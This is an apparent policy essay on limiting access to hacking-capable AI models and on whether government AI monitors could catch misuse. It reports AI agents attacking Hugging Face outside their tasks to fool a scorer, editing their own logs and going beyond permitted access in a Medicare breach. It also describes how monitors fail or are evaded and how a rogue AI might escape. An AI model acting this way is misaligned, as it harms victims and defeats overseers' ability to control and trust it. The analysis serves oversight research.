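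Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the answers had leaked into the training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it also produced an attack that ran commands on a computer when the browser opened a malicious file.

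OpenAI ran these tests and wrote the definition of Critical. The finding is more believable because it delayed OpenAI's own product, but a fearsome reputation could also attract customers. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considers sales to cyber defenders a crucial source of revenue.

OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to give its most advanced hacking functions only to a small group of testers at first. The group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and OpenAI declined to name them. Other defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI gave no date for lifting the limits and admitted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defensive work.

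Choosing customers carefully doesn't prevent a model from attacking someone without being asked. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI tested whether models given extremely hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

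### What the executive order requires

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on reviewing models before release, ten days before the export controls. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, imposes duties only on federal agencies. It gave them 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

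Under the framework, a developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026). These steps are voluntary. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that public release does not depend on government approval.

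Another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a system for reviewing models it creates. Developers also have reason to take the order seriously because its ban on mandatory licensing limits only what agencies may do under that section, leaving their existing legal powers, including export controls, intact. When the June controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Developers who remember that episode may not feel entirely free to skip a voluntary review.

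The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. According to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, the framework excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies they were considering adding them.

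### Access limits as nonproliferation

All three restrictions reduced the number of people who could use a dangerous ability, but left the number of developers unchanged. Anthropic wrote in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that those companies might release them without safeguards. OpenAI announced that Astra had reached its Critical level about five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

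Restricting access still gives defenders time to prepare, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer, and Glasswing is a good example of how to use it. But the American review does not cover open models, which trail closed ones by only months. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy says the review "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese open models such as Kimi K3.

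These limits also depend on either a company's choice or a law poorly suited to the task. Anthropic and OpenAI chose to restrict Mythos Preview and Astra, but a less cautious company could have chosen not to. The government did compel Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 in June, but it used a trade law that limits access by nationality, which is a poor guide to who will misuse AI. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using the model while a Canadian hospital could not. Anthropic cut off both only because it could not tell American users from foreign ones.

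Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that reviews and export controls are far from enough because the greater danger is a superintelligence that nobody controls. Whatever the merits of the ban his group wants, he is right that restricting who can use such a system would offer little protection, since it could escape from the developer's computers before any customer had access.

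### The people left out

Many of those outside these arrangements can't find out what the rules are. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the secrecy leaves researchers and American allies uncertain, and that it is unclear whether any foreign government will be among the "trusted partners" with early access. An ally may run the same software as American banks and hospitals and face the same attackers, and the June order showed that the US government could cut off that ally's access overnight.

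Smaller developers have a related complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were mostly absent from the White House preview, so the big companies know rules that their competitors have not seen. A coalition of groups from the left and right wants the framework published. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that it was still secret on 10 September.

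The White House had explained its position on 3 August, the day before the preview. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and would not "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. That doesn't explain what harm publication would do. There is a reasonable case for keeping the threshold for covered models secret, because a developer who knew the exact test could train a model to score just below it. The case for keeping secret the rules on who reviews a model and which partners see it first is much weaker.

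Access can widen gradually, which is one reply to those who are excluded. Glasswing has partners in more than 15 countries, and security teams can now apply to Anthropic for advanced functions. The executive order also directs the US cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, but it has no similar provision for anyone abroad. Some exclusion is unavoidable, since each new user adds an account that an attacker could steal.

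After the June order, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The same standard could apply to how the companies choose their customers, since a hospital that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away has no more right to a hearing than Anthropic had on 12 June.

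## What a government AI monitor would do

Access controls determine who may use a model, but not what the users or the model itself do afterwards. A government AI monitor is an AI system that a public authority runs, or pays someone else to run, to watch other AI systems while they work and detect dangerous or unlawful use.

Several other arrangements use AI to check AI, but they differ from a government monitor in what they can observe and how they can respond.

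| | Who runs it | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own monitoring | The company that offers the model | Its own customers' requests and its own agents' actions | Refuse a request, ban an account, withdraw the model |
| Private verification | A firm hired by the developer or a regulator | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Report problems or withhold approval |
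| Agents reporting agents | Whoever runs the reporting line | What one agent happens to notice about another | Pass on a tip |
| Government AI monitor | A public authority or its contractor | Records that the law requires from many companies | Alert officials who can order a stop |
| AI that attacks a rogue system | A government | Computers it breaks into | Delete the system or use up its computing power |

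In his interview with Gardels, Schmidt preferred private verification firms, and he had in mind something closer to examining models than monitoring them. An examination can end before a model goes on sale, but monitoring would have to continue for as long as anyone used the model.

Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) describes two hotlines that opened in September, after a series of incidents, to let AI agents report suspected misbehaviour by other agents. Such tips could be useful to a government monitor, but only if a witness is present and willing to report. Trestman's working draft, *Open Watchbot Transparency*, proposes that companies voluntarily let public, open-source auditing agents inspect their systems. This needs no new law, so it could start sooner, but a company with something to hide would not sign up.

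### Guardians, a nanny and defensive AI

The idea of government detectors for dangerous AI is almost twenty years old. In a 2007 talk published by IEET, a think tank concerned with future technologies, the speaker urged governments and security firms to develop detectors and countermeasures for self-willed machine minds, building on the networks that already identified computer viruses.

Amitai Etzioni, of George Washington University, and Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed a legal version in *Keeping AI Legal* (2016). They divide AI into operational programs, which do the work, and oversight programs, which they call AI Guardians. They argue that people cannot oversee operational programs unaided because these programs make many decisions on their own, in ways nobody can follow, and keep learning after launch, so testing them beforehand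 is not enough.

One proposed AI guardian would continuously check a self-driving car's speed and distance from other cars, in case the car had learned to speed by copying human drivers. Another would help a court if a bank's lending program turned down too many Black applicants. It would find out whether the programmers had programmed the lending software to use race or whether the software had picked up the pattern from the data, since the law punishes deliberate offences more harshly.

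The companion article, *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, describes an enforcer with limited powers. If hackers kept breaking into a military contractor's computers, the enforcer would first tell the contractor to improve its defences. If the contractor ignored the warnings, the enforcer would alert the contractor's clients or suspend the contractor's security clearance. Manufacturers and owners would install many of the guardians, while courts and police would use others. People would have an off switch for every system, including the guardians.

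Two of Etzioni and Etzioni's assumptions have aged badly. The first is that a program keeps no record of how it reached a decision. The operator of an AI agent can now save the agent's commands and their results, so a monitor can judge what the agent did without interpreting the model's weights. The second is that guardians would respect privacy better than human inspectors because guardians have no motives or interests of their own. That is harder to believe now that AI agents have attacked systems without being asked, and the officials who read a guardian's reports do have interests.

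The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) had earlier suggested a far more powerful system in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance systems and in control of a huge number of robots. It would hold off the Singularity, the runaway progress that might follow once machines surpass people, until people had worked out how to make it go well. It would prevent any technology that threatened this task, and would have to hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

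Goertzel gives five premises:

- Nobody can practically halt the advance of technology.
- Technology lets people do more and more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources.
- People will become less and less able to monitor it.
- An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a superintelligence that was likely to turn out well.
- A permanent or very long restraint on technology would be undesirable.

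His later journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a nanny that would delay the Singularity forever, which is hard to reconcile with the last premise.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. According to the online reference article *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that programming a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel thinks a nanny is easier because it would not have to keep its goals intact while radically improving itself. But he admits that nobody can specify its goals precisely, so he would program it to stay open to having misunderstood them. He concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too. A system in control of the world's robots might never let anyone correct the mistake.

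Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, would spread the power among many institutions. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he calls for defensive AI to counter rogue AIs, meaning powerful systems that try to carry out harmful goals, whether or not a person intended the harm. His examples of the threat include armies of AI trolls that each study the person they are trying to influence, and millions of computer viruses coordinated in ways no human team could manage. He considers defensive AI a Plan B, needed because some countries will regulate AI badly and some criminals will ignore the rules.

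A network of independent non-profit laboratories in several democracies would build the defensive systems. Governments would provide most of the money but would not run the laboratories, and the rules would forbid using the results for military or economic dominance. The laboratories would share their methods with one another and keep them secret from everyone else, so that attackers could not design around them. National security agencies would help deploy the defences. If one laboratory created a rogue AI, or one member country stopped being a democracy, the others would have systems of similar strength.

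*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) names three kinds of catastrophic risk: chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. A monitor run by a single government might reduce the risks of chaos and loss of control, but it could easily make the concentration of power worse.

### The argument for a state monitor

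None of these proposals quite describes a public agency that watches commercial AI at work. The Etzionis leave much of the watching to owners, Goertzel's nanny would practically be a world government, and Bengio wants laboratories that no government runs. But their reasoning can be combined into an argument for such an agency:

- AI systems act too fast, and in too many places, for human inspectors to follow.
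- Only a comparable AI system can understand what they are doing.
- Private parties lack the authority or the incentive to do the watching.
- Therefore the state must run AI monitors.

A rough calculation supports the first premise. Suppose a million agents each take one action every ten seconds, such as opening a file or sending a command, for a total of 8.64 billion actions a day. A person who checked one action every ten seconds for eight hours would check 2,880, so checking everything would take three million people. Sampling would not solve the problem. An inspector who looked at one action in a thousand would have only about a 5% chance of seeing any part of an attack that took fifty actions.

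The second premise is too strong. The Etzionis compare a guardian to a household circuit breaker, which is much simpler than the electrical system it protects but reliably cuts the power. Recognising a forbidden action can be easier than carrying it out, so a fairly weak model might notice that an agent was guessing passwords. Goertzel and Bengio both want the overseer to be the more intelligent system, because they have in mind an opponent that plans around the overseer's defences. How often such an opponent would get past a weaker monitor is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between ordinary criminals and a very capable rogue AI.

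The third premise's claim about incentives is debatable. Schmidt thought shareholders and the threat of lawsuits would keep well-run Western companies honest, while Bengio expects commercial pressure to make companies sacrifice some safety. The claim about authority is stronger, because a developer can see only what its own customers do. If an attacker used one company's model to find a flaw and another's to write the exploit, each company might see nothing unusual. Companies could agree to share records, but only a public authority can make reluctant ones do so, or order a data centre to disconnect a customer.

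If all three premises are true, a state needs the power to collect records and stop dangerous systems, and it needs AI to make sense of the records. But it doesn't follow that officials must run the AI. A government could license private firms to run it, much as it relies on private auditors to check company accounts, or fund independent laboratories like Bengio's.

Another approach is to build obedience to the law into the agents. *Law-Following AI*, a law article, argues that agents in high-stakes settings should refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. It contrasts them with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their users and break the law whenever that seems worth the risk. For the most sensitive uses, especially in government, anyone deploying an agent would first have to show that it follows the law.

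Agents that refuse unlawful orders would help most when officials are the ones giving those orders, because a monitor that reports to the same officials offers little protection. But a criminal who has downloaded an agent's weights may be able to train the refusals away, and then someone has to notice what the agent is doing.

### If mass destruction became cheap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the case for monitoring much further in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials.

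Bostrom argues that a world which discovered such a technology would almost certainly be devastated unless it could reliably stop individuals and small groups from using it. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones. AI would screen the recordings, and human officers would decide when to step in. He does not claim to know that such a technology is possible.

The monitoring would have to be nearly total. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass destruction, a world of eight billion people would contain 8,000 of them, and a system that stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

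Goertzel's second premise describes the same danger, and AI could create it by giving novices an expert's skill. As long as dangerous models need rented chips or a company's servers, an authority could watch data centres rather than people's homes. But once a dangerous model fits on a home computer, the authority would have to monitor private devices or rely on other barriers, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Bostrom also assumes that no cheap defence exists, so progress on resilience would weaken the case for watching everyone.

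### An agent probes a hospital network

A more ordinary case shows how a monitor might work. At two in the morning, an agent begins probing a hospital's network.

Evidence of the attack is spread across several organisations' records. The hospital's security software logs hundreds of attempts to sign in to a server that staff use from home, all from an address in a commercial data centre. The data centre's operator knows which customer is renting those machines and how hard the chips are working. If the agent uses a company's model, that company has the most revealing record, which includes the agent's goal, its commands and their results. The law would have to specify which records each organisation must send automatically. For example, hospitals might send every security alert, while model providers might keep their logs and release part of one when an official asks.

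The monitor links the address to the customer and finds that the same machines contacted eleven other hospitals that night. This is enough for an official to request the agent's log. The log shows that the agent looked up a published flaw in the server's software and is now writing a program to exploit it. The monitor also lists innocent explanations, since hospitals sometimes hire security testers to do this.

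The monitor then has to rank the alert against others. If it flagged one in a million of the 8.64 billion daily actions in the earlier calculation, it would produce 8,640 alerts a day. An analyst who spent ten minutes on each could handle 48 in a shift, so the agency would need 180 analysts a day, although merging alerts about the same customer would reduce that. The monitor could rank alerts by multiplying the probability of an attack by the damage it would do. A 2% chance of a $50 million hospital shutdown has an expected cost of $1 million, so that alert should come before one about a nearly certain $10,000 fraud. Urgency matters too, because an agent already writing an exploit may finish within minutes.

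A duty officer reads the summary and checks it against the original records, because the monitor could be wrong. She phones the hospital and learns that nobody there has arranged a test. She still doesn't know who is responsible. The customer may be a criminal, someone whose account was stolen, or a company whose agent has gone beyond its instructions. In *Infinite Potential*, a 2025 exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correctly attributing the attack emerged as key to shaping the international response. In the hospital case, the officer can stop the agent before she knows who is responsible.

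Her order should be as narrow as the danger allows. She tells the data centre to cut those machines off from the outside, save a copy of their memory and logs, and leave other customers alone. The model provider suspends the account. A judge reviews the order within a day, and it lapses without the judge's approval. Because an attack can move faster than a phone call, the law might also let the monitor itself block a connection for a few minutes while a person decides. That would be the Etzionis' circuit breaker, and it should cut off the attacking machines rather than the hospital, whose systems have to keep running if the alarm is false.

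The process is harder if the attacker runs downloaded weights on his own computers. There is no provider's log and no data centre to instruct, so the monitor has only network records and the order must go to an internet provider. If the computers are abroad, the officer can only warn the other government. An unregistered training run would call for similar steps, but the evidence, such as chip registers and electricity records, would arrive more slowly. Since a run takes weeks or months, officials would usually have time to inspect the site before ordering a stop.

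### When the agent has already spread

An order to one data centre would be useless against an AI that had copied itself around the world. The RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if such a system threatened the government or human survival. It finds none of them reliable.

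The first is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI depends on. One warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A building with metal siding and no windows would cut the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, which may protect the data centres the attack is meant to disable. The pulse could also wreck power grids, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for a first strike.

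The second option is to shut down the internet. The United States might be able to disable the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, since nine of the twelve organisations that operate its central servers are based there, but a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting the network would mean dealing with more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

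The third option is to use other AI against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin", an idea from Vermeer's colleague Edward Geist, would copy themselves from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options but highly speculative. A hunter that people could keep under control might be too constrained to beat an opponent with no such limits, although it could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. A monitor involves the same trade-off, because giving it more freedom to act against other systems also lets it do more damage if it goes wrong.

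Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. He deliberately excludes local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre. A monitor's alert could trigger these measures while an AI was still in one place. His study therefore strengthens the case for early detection, but it does not test whether a monitor could provide it.

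### What governments run in 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI in the United States have much of the expertise a monitor would need. Schmidt praised such institutes for learning to measure and continuously check frontier models. But they test what a model can do and don't track what agents do for customers. The voluntary American review under Executive Order 14409 also covers models only before release.

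The new American chip rule, Malaysia's planned disclosures and Nvidia's tracking software could supply some of the records a monitor would need, and the United States and China could use their incident channel to pass on a warning. None of these is a government AI monitor, because none combines records from model providers, data centres and networks to watch what agents are doing. An intelligence agency could already be running one, and would have good reason to keep it secret.

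China's policy of using AI to govern AI may be closer to the proposal, but the phrase could cover anything from a filter for chatbot answers to a system that tracks agents across the country. The policy alone does not show that China has such a tracking system. Schmidt told Gardels that generative AI challenges the Chinese state's monopoly on information. He wondered whether the authorities would punish the computer, the user, the developer or the training data if a system produced something the censors forbid. A Chinese monitor would therefore probably look for forbidden speech as well as attacks on hospitals.

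## Whether AI monitors would catch misuse

The best evidence on whether a government AI monitor would work is OpenAI's experience monitoring its own agents. The agents attacked other organisations in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI found out only afterwards.

### What a monitor needs

To catch misuse, a monitor needs access to the activity and a rule that defines what counts as irresponsible. It must be capable enough to recognise when an agent breaks the rule, and do so while someone can still act. It must also raise few enough false alarms that people keep reading its alerts.

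METR, an AI safety research organisation, has described a simple monitor that reviews each action an agent proposes and, if the action looks harmful, pauses the work so a person can check it. The Indian Express reports that METR found several ways this process could fail. The monitor's criteria may not cover a harmful action, the monitor may never see it, the agent may evade detection, or the human reviewer may approve it by mistake.

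These failures compound. Suppose a monitor receives the records of 90% of dangerous sessions (a session is one agent's work on one task) and recognises 95% of those as dangerous, and officials act in time on 80% of the resulting alerts. Together they would stop about 68% of the attacks (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8). Perfect recognition would raise that only to 72%, so a better model can't make up for missing records or slow officials.

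### The arithmetic of rare events

Now suppose agents run a billion sessions a day, 100 of them are dangerous, and the monitor catches 95 of those. The monitor's usefulness depends mostly on how often it flags harmless sessions as dangerous. The table uses the same analyst capacity as the hospital example, 48 alerts checked per shift.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Analysts needed each day |
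|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,500 | 20,800 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 | 210 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 23 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100 | About half | 4 |

A monitor that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless sessions would produce a million false alerts a day, along with 95 alerts for real attacks. Analysts who had opened thousands of alerts without finding an attack would probably start closing them unread. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one in a million, analysts could manage the workload, although about eleven alerts in twelve would still be false. At every false-alert rate in the table, the monitor misses five attacks a day, or about 1,800 a year.

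Few real alert rates are public, but OpenAI has published some for the monitor that watches its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing it. It raised none at the highest level. At that rate, a billion sessions a day would produce 10,000 to 50,000 alerts a day, including false alarms. Reviewing them would take roughly 200 to 1,000 analysts, a large staff but one a government could hire.

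OpenAI also says this monitor flagged everything that employees had separately reported. That is a fairly weak test, since employees presumably notice only the more obvious cases.

An authority could reduce its analysts' load by having a second, more careful monitor check the first one's alerts. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed one false alert in a thousand, it would cut a million false alerts to a thousand. If it confirmed 95% of the real attacks passed to it, about 90 of the original 100 attacks would reach an analyst. This works only if the second monitor does not repeat the first one's mistakes.

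### What OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. The agents were supposed to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

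Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, from a pattern in security alerts that it had used a language model to sort, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When it published the disclosure on 16 July, it had already cut off the agents' access but did not know whose they were. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

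OpenAI had received several earlier warnings. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives these dates:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet when they were not allowed to.
- **27 June.** A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test who were using a message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test.
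- **5 July.** Another alert followed the failure of an internal service. Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, took it offline and made repairs. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, four days before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

OpenAI therefore had much of the evidence, and its security tools raised alarms, but people judged each alarm by itself and treated it as a technical fault to repair. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. The AI monitors that read agents' reasoning might have connected the alarms, but OpenAI used them mainly on its staff's coding agents rather than on research tests. It had also switched off some safeguards during the tests to measure what the models could do without them.

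The agents did not raise the alarm either. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board quickly joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their task. War on the Rocks reports that some refused to take part, but according to The National Law Review, none alerted a researcher. This weakens the case for relying on agents to report one another, though the two hotlines for that purpose opened only in September.

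OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed this monitoring after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover the company's safeguards. The change in procedure may matter more. On 27 June the test kept running because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they receive one of the most serious alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is false.

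Half an hour would probably have been fast enough. On 11 July, the agents went from first seeing Hugging Face's internal data to running commands on its servers in less than twelve hours.

### The Medicare breach

The Australian case took much longer to come to light. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Services Australia statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

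Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. It told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff there read the message a day and a half later, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the breach on 19 September.

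The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to find the incident and another 29 to report it, and the agency took five to respond. A law that made companies send such records to a monitor automatically could have removed most of the 29-day reporting delay. It would have shortened the time to find the breach only if the monitor had recognised it sooner than OpenAI did.

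Nobody at Services Australia had noticed the breach. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing in October that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Hugging Face, which used AI to sort its security alerts, caught a far larger attack within days. Many public bodies are probably more like Services Australia, so a monitor that relied on victims' alerts would miss attacks on the organisations least able to defend themselves.

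Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 graphics chips to review about 50 petabytes of data. It had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Watching agents as they work is faster. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitored training models in real time during tests and had reported a later breach to the state government of New South Wales within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That is much better than 83 days, but still four times as long as the agents needed on 11 July.

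### Four kinds of behaviour that monitors tend to miss

Chetan Arora, who studies software and cybersecurity at Monash University, told The Indian Express that current monitoring is particularly likely to miss four kinds of behaviour.

A monitor that judges each session separately will miss a slow, persistent attempt at misuse in which no single step looks dramatic enough to set off an alarm. To catch it, the monitor needs a record of what the same customer or agent did in previous weeks.

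Another difficulty is coordination that is visible only across a group of agents. Arora says none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack looked suspicious individually. That seems too strong given what their records contained, but no single record showed the scale of the attack. The same problem arises when agents from different companies work together, which strengthens the case for a public monitor that can combine their records.

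Agents may also edit the logs of their own activity. The newspaper reports that about one in five of the agents tried to do this. METR's narrower finding is that at least 20% expressed clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7% of the transcripts contained successful alterations. All the alterations METR found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's account. Either way, a monitor should read records that the agent cannot change.

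The agents showed little interest in altering the record of their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. They often wrote there explicitly that they wanted to fool the scorer. This text may help a monitor less when a person is behind the attack, because a criminal can tell an agent that it is doing an authorised security test, and the agent's reasoning may then look entirely innocent.

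Arora's last example is an agent that uses a permitted tool for a purpose nobody intended. The monitor can have access to every action and still fail to detect the misuse unless it also has information about what the agent was supposed to be doing.

More generally, he argues that a monitoring system "can only be as good as the boundary it checks against". He uses "delegated-autonomy boundary" to mean the point at which an agent exceeds the authority someone gave it. Many organisations never write that boundary down. An agent may also gain access to one tool after another until it can do far more than anyone approved.

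In the Medicare case, the agent was assigned to summarise public information. When it was denied access by one route, it tried another, and Arora thinks the system should have treated this as a warning sign. That rule is sensible, but on its own it would be far too broad for a national monitor. If one harmless session in a hundred included a second attempt after a refusal, a billion sessions a day would produce ten million alerts. The monitor would need more information, such as whether the second attempt exceeded the agent's permissions.

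"Irresponsible use" is therefore too vague for a government monitor to apply. The National Law Review suggests that regulators prohibit specific conduct, such as an AI system leaving its permitted environment, entering other systems without authorisation, or misleading the people who oversee it. A law could also require a record of what each powerful agent is permitted to do, which the monitor could compare with the logs. Dangerous work that looks legitimate at each step, such as some biological research, would be much harder to define in this way.

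### When the monitor has the same flaws

A deeper objection is that the monitor is itself an AI model. A monitor built much like the agents it watches may miss the same things they do, or even side with them. A smaller, cheaper monitor may not understand what a more capable agent is doing.

METR faced both problems during its investigation. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and its staff had six days at OpenAI's offices. They left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack.

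These AI reviewers missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also missed some of the tampering, probably because the agents had used complicated background processes that the reviewers found hard to follow.

The AI reviewers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had a second reviewer check the case, and it replied that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying, partly because other agents had approved it.

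METR did not catch any reviewer lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed. It also did not give the same transcripts to an unrelated model, so it is unclear how much the reviewers' errors came from a shared origin and how much from AI models' general unreliability. METR thinks human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but they could not have read the material in six days. Even the AI analysis cost about $400,000, or roughly $300 per transcript. At that price, reviewing a billion sessions a day would cost $300 billion a day, so a monitor would have to review nearly all of them much more quickly.

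An authority could try to avoid shared flaws by using a model from a different developer. Hugging Face ended up doing this after the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the attack records it gave them. It turned to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which helped it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. This shows that an unrelated model, and probably a weaker one than those behind the attack, can do useful work. But Hugging Face had already found the attack that GLM-5.2 was studying, and no other model analysed the same records. Models from different developers may also share flaws, because companies train on much of the same public text and sometimes on the answers of each other's models.

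There is better evidence for giving the monitor a narrower task. Hugging Face's system only had to separate real signals from noise in security data, and it found the attack. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June and 19 July came from a security tool that detected unusual network or account activity without having to understand the agents' plans. The June alert failed because people misread it. An agent is also less likely to get past a narrow tool with a good explanation, because the tool doesn't take explanations as input. Narrow tools are weak at detecting the last of Arora's four behaviours, in which the activity looks normal and only the purpose is wrong.

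The remaining option is to use several independent monitors and investigate when any of them raises an alarm. If two monitors each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, both will miss the same attack only 0.25% of the time. With 100 dangerous sessions a day, about one would get past both monitors every four days, compared with five a day for a single monitor. But if the monitors share a weakness that makes them all miss the same 4% of attacks, about four a day will still get through, however many similar monitors the authority adds. Each added monitor also produces its own false alarms.

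METR's second reviewer was a copy of the first and made the assessment worse. Having two independent organisations investigate worked better. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company held evidence that the other needed, but they compared it only after the attack was over.

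## Who would control the monitors

A public monitor could have compared OpenAI's evidence with Hugging Face's while the attack was still going on, but only by collecting records from both companies. The more records a monitor collects, the more its operators could abuse them. This leads to the main objection to government AI monitors:

- To recognise misuse, a monitor must read what people ask AI to do and what the AI does for them.
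- Such records reveal private lives, business plans and political dissent.
- A government that holds the records, and has the strongest AI to search them, faces few checks.
- Therefore the monitor could do more harm than the misuse it prevents.

Records of chatbot conversations are revealing. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. Companies paste in contracts and source code, and an opposition group may use a chatbot to draft its leaflets.

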